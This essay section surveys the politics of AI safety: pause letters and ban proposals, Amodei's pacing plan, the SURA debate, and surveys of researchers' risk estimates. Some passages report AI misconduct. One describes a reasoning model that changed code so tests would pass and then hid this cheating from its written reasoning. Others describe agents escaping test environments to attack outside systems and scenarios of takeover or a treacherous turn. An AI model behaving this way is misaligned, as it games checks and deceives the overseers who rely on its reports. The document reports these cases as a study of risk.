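The break came in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In 2015 the same institute had denied wanting to slow AI research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk. They did not ask for a pause on AI development in general, and they called for public funding of technical safety research. They still wanted the research both sides had recommended in 2015, but no longer thought it would be ready in time without a delay. None of the large laboratories paused, and Musk started an AI company that year.

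Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine a week later, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

The heads of the leading companies didn't sign the pause letter either, but two months later Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed too. The statement no longer avoids alarm, but it doesn't call for a ban, which is why people who were racing to build AI could sign it. Bengio's signature shows how far opinion had moved, since in 2015 he had feared that talk of extinction would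 confuse the public.

MIRI went further than most. It turned from research to advocacy in January 2024 and announced in May that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The group continuing its mathematical work left that year, while a new team studied how countries could verify that others had stopped. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares proposed that nobody be allowed to run more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also wanted governments to outlaw publishing research into more powerful AI techniques. Unlike the pause letter, this is a ban on AI research in the literal sense that Alexander had ruled out.

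In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did people from far outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The prohibition would cover only superintelligence, so ordinary AI products could keep improving. Control research would be necessary for lifting the ban, because the scientific consensus would have to rest on evidence. Nobody could legally build a superintelligence to test, so that evidence would have to come from research done before one exists. Someone who agrees with Ng that such early research is unproductive should expect the ban to be permanent.

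The next statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the companies and was much milder. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the 1,134 people who had signed it by 28 July 2026. The total later reached 1,171. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

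The letter's request is closer to the modest programme than the headlines suggested. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a request to slow AI. The signatories had asked for a means of slowing AI without asking anyone to use it. Someone who opposes a slowdown could still want that means to exist, though a sceptic may suspect that governments will use it once they have it.

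In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, states the main objection in its title. A ban has to start below the level of ability that is dangerous, and nobody knows what that level is, so a cautious threshold may cover systems that people already use. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

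| Text | Restriction | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months, for the most powerful models | Warned of losing control of civilisation |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | Ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| Prohibition call, October 2025 | Superintelligence, until scientists and the public agree to it | Mentioned extinction among other fears |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None, but tools for slowing down | Warned of progress too fast to understand or control |
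| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its precursors, with a pause on advanced AI | Assumes superintelligence is too dangerous to allow |

### Whether research can keep up

People who want restrictions usually argue that safety research is losing a race. Suppose that solving the control problem would take 50 years at the present pace, and that AI dangerous enough to need the solution is 10 years away. These numbers are invented, but they show what follows. The problem gets solved in time only if

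pace of research × years available ≥ 50

where the present pace is 1. Doubling the research effort gives 2 × 10 = 20, which is well short. The field would need to work five times as fast, or delay dangerous AI by another 40 years. It could also combine the two. If research went three times as fast and restrictions stretched the 10 years to 17, the product would be 51.

On this model, research and restrictions each make the other more valuable. An extra year is worth three times as much to a field that works three times as fast, and working faster is of little use if there is no time left. Someone can also move from supporting the modest programme to supporting a ban without changing their mind about research, if they come to think fewer years are available.

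One objection to a pause is that nobody knows how many years of work the control problem needs. If it needs 15, a somewhat larger research programme is enough. Safety research may also speed up without anyone stopping development, because it is easier to double a small field than to slow a huge industry, and safety researchers can use AI in their own work. They also learn more from stronger models, so a pause could slow the research it was meant to help.

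Amodei used a version of this last point to explain why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria (Amodei, 2026). Ng reasoned in much the same way in 2015, but this reasoning is now an argument for slowing down. Amodei thinks that researchers can finally learn plenty from current models, and that AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically sped up progress since the summer of 2026. If so, time for research is both more useful and scarcer than it was in 2023.

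Research may be unable to solve some problems at any pace. The essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* discusses the problems that would remain after alignment was solved, and argues that researchers shouldn't assume direct research is the answer. The alternatives it lists include a pause, and first building AI assistants of about human ability to help with these problems, which depends on stopping at that level.

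### Whether the first failure would be the last

Even fast research might not help, the argument continues, if it depends on learning from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but some faults appear only in space, where nobody can reach the probe. A fault in a superintelligence would be worse, because it could kill the engineers before they could learn from it.

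Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, answered an earlier form of this argument in 2022. He accepted that people might have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but denied that they could learn nothing from earlier attempts. Weaker systems can fail in instructive ways without killing anyone. The space probe comparison partly supports him, since engineers do land probes on Mars and rely heavily on ground tests to do it.

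Amodei's forecast also counts against the idea of a single, final failure. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People would survive such a disaster and learn from it. The argument depends on whether warnings like this come before a fatal failure and leave people enough time to respond. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a scenario without any such warning.

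### How safety research can do harm

Some of the worried make a stronger claim, that control research can increase the danger, which would make *r* negative in the small-chance calculation.

The simplest way this can happen is by speeding up AI. Training on human feedback, for instance, made models easier to direct and so easier to sell. Concern about safety has also helped create AI companies. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI seven months after Alexander's 2015 essay, partly because they feared that someone careless would build powerful AI first. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 for similar reasons. Amodei wants Anthropic to set an example that competitors copy, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that this works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

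Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that such a company draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top. The counterargument is that Google and others would have built these systems anyway, with fewer safety researchers around. Both claims depend on what would have happened without the company, so evidence can't settle them. But they concern companies more than research, since a university laboratory that studies off switches doesn't start a race.

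Research can also reassure people falsely. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models' scores on popular safety tests with their general ability. Scores on many of the tests closely tracked general ability, including scores on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore report rising safety scores when its models had only become more capable.

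An OpenAI study from March 2025 shows a more worrying form of the problem. A reasoning model cheated on programming tasks, often by changing code so that the tests would pass. It tended to mention the cheating in the reasoning it wrote out beforehand, so a second model could catch it by reading that reasoning. When the researchers trained the model not to write such thoughts, it often kept cheating without mentioning it, and anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked.

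These findings are a good reason to distrust some safety results, but safety researchers discovered them. Without their work, companies would still have used the same tests and might have trained models the same way.

A third argument, which is harder to test, is that if alignment work fixes the small faults that frighten people, it may remove the warnings that would have led them to slow down. Herd and cousin_it (2026) discussed this point in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, a debate over how the worried should divide their money and effort, according to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an AI-written summary. The summary also gives the reply that holding back the work to let the warnings happen, then doing it at the last minute, is like playing chicken with the headlights off. People would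 also get hurt in the accidents that were supposed to serve as warnings.

All three arguments are stronger against some kinds of work than others. Research that exposes faults, such as tests for deception, produces warnings and does little to help developers build stronger models. Making a model behave better in ordinary use is more likely to speed up sales and hide deeper faults. A funder who takes these harms seriously should therefore shift money towards exposing faults rather than stop funding control research.

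### Amodei's plan to slow down without stopping

Amodei proposes something between the modest programme and a ban. His September essay argued for slowing down because of the acceleration and because AI agents at OpenAI and other companies had got out of test environments and attacked outside systems. He set out three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

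In November he turned this into principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept evaluators inside the company. Governments could block training that was too risky. A speed limit would prevent AI from taking over its own development, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

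He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and people can build it safely. The first reason repeats the 2015 worry that research would move abroad. The third depends on technical work succeeding, so his plan needs control research even more than a ban would. He thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

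A wait of 60 to 90 days is long enough to test a model and fix faults that people already know how to fix. It is short for open research problems, some of which researchers have worked on for ten years without success. Several waits in a row would add up, but only if companies used each one for safety work rather than to prepare the next model.

Amodei's critics object for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning that race. The November plan partly answers this, since it would give powers to governments and outsiders. It would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz welcomes both provisions, but objects that careful management of the kind Amodei describes may work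 for today's systems and still be "woefully inadequate" for a superintelligence.

### Against SURA

Alexander's essay *Against SURA*, from the autumn of 2026, started an argument among people who agree that the danger is grave. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander defines it as the view that companies that take alignment seriously should stop even if they expect others to race on, that their employees should quit, and that a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

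Alexander thinks Plan A, a global pause, is best but unlikely. Under Plan C, the fallback if the pause fails, the more careful companies build up a lead and use it to make their AI safe before the less careful ones catch up. His main objection to SURA is that it helps Plan A only by damaging Plan C, because it removes the careful people from the leading companies.

The disagreement becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Let *a* be the chance of a global pause and *c* the chance that things go well without one. If we assume that a pause always ends well, the overall chance of a good outcome is

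a + (1 − a) × c

Suppose *a* is 10% and *c* is 50%, for a total of 55%. If SURA raises the chance of a pause to 15% but lowers *c* by a tenth, to 45%, the total falls to about 53%, so SURA does harm. If *c* starts at 10% instead, the total without SURA is 19%. With SURA, *a* is again 15% and *c* falls to 9%, raising the total to about 23%. Two people can agree about SURA's effects and still disagree about whether to support it, if one thinks alignment during a race has a fair chance and the other thinks it is almost hopeless.

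Mowshowitz accepts that a large share of the good outcomes may come from Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a moderate version of SURA would lower *c* at all, and thinks it might raise it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a company that stops research into stronger models, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else stops. That would protect much of Plan C and add to control research. Irving admits that it may be hard to get a company to promise this, because it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether the others were really following.

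Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who has admired Alexander since his teens, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Plan C amounts to the openly nationalistic case for racing, which is that AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and so we must get there first. Every company and country can make this argument, and the world is worse if they all act on it. Alexander replied that racing was never his first choice. He would prefer a mutual pause or, failing that, a pause agreed among the most careful companies, though he accepts that they may not reach an agreement.

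Plan C also has a practical weakness, because its research has to fit into whatever lead the careful companies have. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is in effect following such a plan and may end up with a lead of less than a month. Amodei denies that this is his strategy and says the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Either way, a month would allow far less research than the modest programme's supporters had in mind, even with a very large staff.

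### Whether to frighten the public

The worried disagree about alarm almost as much as about bans. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. Alexander had worried about the same thing in 2015.

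Grace disagrees. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she writes that getting the public involved is not very dangerous, though some people treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that nobody should wake. She also thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than the risk of stopping too much. People who fear that a halt would last forever remind her of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again.

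Both can cite the events of September 2026 in their support. Within days of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the heads of rival companies had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, which no open letter had achieved, but the organised backlash had also grown. Amodei's essay, the incidents and the resignation came so close together that nobody can tell how much each contributed to either result.

### Who still supports the research

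In 2015, Alexander described people who were worried about AI and wanted research instead of restrictions. Few prominent worried people still hold that view. The closest may be Nora Belrose, who was head of interpretability at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI when she wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment researchers need to work with strong models, and that a pause would push development to less careful countries and lead to a sudden jump when it ended. But she put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%, which makes her almost a sceptic. Those who hold the 2015 view now are mostly people like her and sceptics who support research but oppose new laws.

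A larger group wants research with restrictions. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why most clearly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he names three things that make it possible to develop advanced AI safely: progress in safety, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. A company that makes progress in safety but can't measure risk might not know that its methods had fallen behind. If it can also measure risk but can't hold development back, it might know this and be unable to stop. Amodei and Alexander belong to this group, although they disagree about a pause. So do the signatories of the 2023 letter who wanted time for research. They all want far more control research than a couple of bright people could do.

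MIRI, Grace and the supporters of the Sanders bill put restrictions first, but that doesn't mean they oppose research. MIRI thinks alignment research is very unlikely to succeed in time, which is a reason to seek more time and doesn't imply that the work is worthless. It also does its own technical research on how to verify a halt. But people who put restrictions first have less reason to put additional money into alignment research, and may not want to help a sceptic argue that research makes a ban unnecessary.

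Herd and cousin_it initially disagreed about where the next dollar should go. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were willing to publish. By then, their positions had "converged a lot". According to Barlark, cousin_it thought activism to slow AI was undervalued and wanted to move some money towards it. Herd thought the answer depended on the project, and gave priority to finding out whether alignment results on today's models predict anything about superhuman ones. They ended up recommending both kinds of work.

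Their compromise on resignations is that, ideally, fewer than 5% of the alignment staff at AI companies would quit in protest, along with a larger share of those building stronger models. If every worried employee left, only the optimists would remain to judge whether the systems were safe. The strict form of SURA instead calls on alignment researchers to leave along with everyone else. Its supporters can still favour control research at universities and independent institutes, but they oppose it inside the companies that have the strongest models to study.

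## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most of the people quoted so far are prominent and may not be typical of their field. Surveys are a better guide to what ordinary AI researchers think. A majority want more safety research, but they disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and whether it should develop faster or slower.

### Support for more safety research

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Her team asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now. The five possible answers ran from "much less" to "much more". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results up to 2023. AI Impacts published the 2024 survey in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.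 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in a separate 2019 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 22% | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 68% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 | – | 72% |

AI Impacts put most questions to a random part of its sample, so fewer people answered this one than the table suggests. There were 167 responses in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. The 2022 figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the small rise to 2023 could be chance. The rise from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 is too large to be chance. It also came before the release of ChatGPT, since the 2022 survey closed in early August.

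The figures have been steady since 2022, but they measure how much priority respondents want safety research to have relative to the present. Funding for this research grew many times over between 2016 and 2024, so someone who answered "more" in both years was probably asking for a much larger effort the second time.

The definition AI Impacts gave respondents covered any AI-related research that aims mainly to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than to improve what they can do. Its examples, listed in Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint, were making machine learning easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Policy research is technical only in a loose sense, so the 70% figure measures support for more than technical control research.

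In 2023, half the respondents also saw an example about finding and reducing bias in AI models. Adding it made no significant difference, which suggests that people were responding more to the general idea of safety than to any one example. It also means that a researcher who cares about biased lending software but dismisses talk of extinction could have answered "more".

Zhang and colleagues also used a broad definition. They described safety research as work to make AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which is close to ordinary engineering. Because the definitions differ, their 68% can't show that opinion had already shifted by 2019, but it does suggest that majority support doesn't depend on AI Impacts' exact wording. The two teams weren't fully independent, though, since Zhang and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had worked with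 Grace on the 2016 survey.

Three in ten respondents to the 2023 survey wanted safety research to have the same priority as before, or less. Journalists have sometimes overstated the agreement among researchers. Pillay (2024), for example, wrote in *Time* that AI researchers "all agree" that safety research should be a priority.

### Disagreement about risk and speed

The same researchers gave very different answers about extinction. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions of the question:

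| What the respondent had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

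All respondents were also asked to assume that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. Yet 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of that group still gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents therefore don't fit easily among either the sceptics or the worried, because they were optimistic on balance but saw a risk that most people would find alarming in any other technology.

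Researchers were also divided over the best pace for AI progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% chose the current speed, and 38% chose somewhat or much faster.

These figures set a rough minimum on support for something like the modest programme. If 70% wanted more priority for safety research and 65% did not want slower progress, at least 35% must have held both views, because the two groups total 135%. The true share could be as high as 65%. The calculation treats the people who answered each question as interchangeable, which is reasonable because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. 62% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, so by the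 same method at least 32% wanted more safety research despite a fairly low estimate of the danger.

In the survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This suggests that the kind of researcher Alexander described in 2015, who dismissed the panic but supported research on controlling AI, is common.

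### Two views of AI

AI Impacts measured how worried researchers were but said less about why they differed. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who replied, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through an AI safety fellowship.

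The respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field found that their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they behave badly. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Some of the links between these opinions are weak, so many people probably hold a mixture.

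Field reports that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risk, although the table of results has 77%. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. The industry group agreed most strongly that the risks are overstated, yet was the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. That group had fewer than 20 people, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the engineering view of safety held by sceptics such as LeCun.

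Field also tested people's knowledge of terms from safety research. For instrumental convergence, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The people who knew least were also the least concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that is hard to check, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

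That is possible, but the causation could equally run the other way. People who are already worried have a reason to read about AI risk that people who think it is nonsense lack. A job in AI safety could also produce both the knowledge and the worry, since it teaches people the vocabulary and surrounds them with worried colleagues, and Field deliberately recruited people with such jobs. The terms come from the writing of worried people, so knowing them partly reflects time spent in those circles. The link is also modest. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

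One part of the study could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent a short passage to read, then asked for the ratings again. Three passages were warnings by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no clear difference between the passages. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But five minutes of reading doesn't make someone familiar with a subject, and only 87 people finished this part, or about 22 per passage, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. The examples of Hanson and LeCun don't support the idea either, since both have argued with people worried about AI for years and remain unconvinced.

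### Who answers

The oldest complaint about these surveys is that the wrong people answer them. It led to a public quarrel in 2016, when Etzioni attacked the survey used in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom and Müller ran that survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. They questioned four groups, including people at a conference on human-level AI and the 100 most-cited researchers in the field. They warned those 100 in their letter that the results would reflect researchers' real views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but only 29 replied. The letter also said the results would be used in Bostrom's book, which could have attracted some people and put off others.

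Etzioni ran his own survey, asking 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American association of AI researchers, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline was that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

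Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone can expect it in 40 years and still be very worried. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so he was one of the experts the headline described as unconcerned. Bostrom and Müller had asked about the danger, and more than half of their respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

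Etzioni was right to question the older sample, and his own respondents were undoubtedly experts. But Dafoe and Russell were right about the more important point, that his survey is not evidence about risk. It is decent evidence about timing, which is a separate question.

AI Impacts later took more care over who replied. In its *FAQ* (2025), Grace explains that the invitation to the 2023 survey described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and that respondents could receive $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so sceptics can't have left in large numbers when they saw the extinction questions. Only 10% said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else.

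These checks make it unlikely that a few committed activists produced the results, but they don't fully establish what the 85% who didn't respond think. Suppose 70% of the 15% who responded want more safety research. A majority of everyone contacted would then support it if at least 47% of those who didn't respond do too. That seems likely, but it is an assumption.

Some sceptics also distrust the organisation. Grace wants dangerous AI stopped, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, funded the surveys. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so the team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on payments meant to attract people who wouldn't otherwise respond. The questions and anonymised answers are public, so readers can check the analysis.

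### How wording changes the answers

The survey's estimates of extinction risk are inconsistent, for reasons unrelated to who replied. Respondents who were asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI gave a median probability of 10%, while the median for extinction caused by AI advances in general was 5%. The general risk includes the risk from loss of control, so it should be at least as high. Naming a cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "full of contradictions".

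Answers about timing vary even more. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every job by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists this sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about the field are more likely to take part.

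Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to framing. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but some of those who wrote "5%" may have meant little more than "unlikely, but possible".

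Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted one of AI Impacts' extinction questions. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Attendees had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, though the slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed to the gap.

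These problems affect the extinction figures more than the finding that researchers support safety research. People can say whether they want more or less research more consistently than they can estimate a probability, and three surveys in a row since 2022 have given nearly the same result. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence that most researchers want more safety research than that they think the risk is exactly 5%.

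### An open question instead of a probability

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London argue that it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities at all, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides the variety of their views. Someone whose main concern is that a few companies control the technology cannot express that concern in an estimate of the chance of extinction.

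For a survey in June and July 2024, researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the analysed responses come to about 4% of the people invited. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Answers ranged from "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" to "Nothing, it's just a software."

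The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for only 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and that policymakers should address the harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones.

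The 3% figure suggests that extinction does not dominate researchers' thoughts. It is weaker evidence that they dismiss the risk, because the question asked for a single greatest worry. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. The figure also depends on how answers were categorized. Alignment and control (4.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Together with existential risk, they come to about 10%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category, which is close to the share for malicious use.

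The two surveys agree more when their questions are more alike. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how much concern each of 11 possible AI problems deserved. False information came first, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh for extreme concern, behind inequality and bias. Many researchers therefore seem to consider catastrophe a real possibility but not their main worry.

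O'Donovan and colleagues also found that opinions depended on expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things people can. About half the respondents thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. People who didn't think AGI was inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

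An open question shows what is on researchers' minds, but finding out whether they would rule something out takes a probability question. To support modest control research, they need only consider catastrophe possible or want the work for other reasons.

### What "prioritise more" leaves open

Researchers who answered the safety question did not have to specify how much more they wanted, so one who would hire ten more people and one who would spend another billion dollars could choose the same answer. They also did not have to choose among kinds of research, unlike the 53 specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues.

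The question also asked what "society" should prioritise, which could mean governments, companies or donors, and didn't mention anything they would have to give up. People usually ask for more of a good thing when there seems to be no trade-off. When respondents to the 2016 and 2023 surveys had to compare work on Russell's version of the alignment problem with work on other problems in AI, most did not consider it more valuable.

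The 2023 survey's closest question to restrictions was the one about the speed of AI progress, which didn't mention laws or bans. It asked respondents to assume that every project would slow down equally, which removed one of the main objections to a pause, the fear that careless competitors would get ahead. Even with that assumption, only 35% preferred slower progress.

Opinion may have changed since. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is well above the 35% in the 2023 survey, but the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, while the new one was about only the most advanced systems. Neither figure shows how many of those who want more safety research would accept a slowdown to give it time.

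## Joint statements and policies that cross the divide

Since 2015, several groups have written joint statements for both sceptics and people worried about AI risk to sign. These can show what the two sides will accept in a single text, which surveys can't do because they collect opinions individually. In one way the statements are better evidence than a survey, because signatories could see exactly what they were agreeing to. But the easiest way to win another signature is to delete whatever the next person objects to, so the omissions can matter as much as the contents.

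### Agreeing on what to do but not why

People can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gave the example of protecting endangered species. People can support the same law because they think we have obligations to nature itself, want to keep ecosystems stable, or hope that an obscure plant will contain a medicine.

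Sunstein's best example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged it to set the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime. The commission abandoned both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had been imposing.

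An agreement of this kind also makes losing easier to bear. As Sunstein put it, people whose side loses a case "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has declared their deeper beliefs wrong. In an article the following year, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he wrote that people reach such agreements by moving to something more particular when they disagree about an abstraction.

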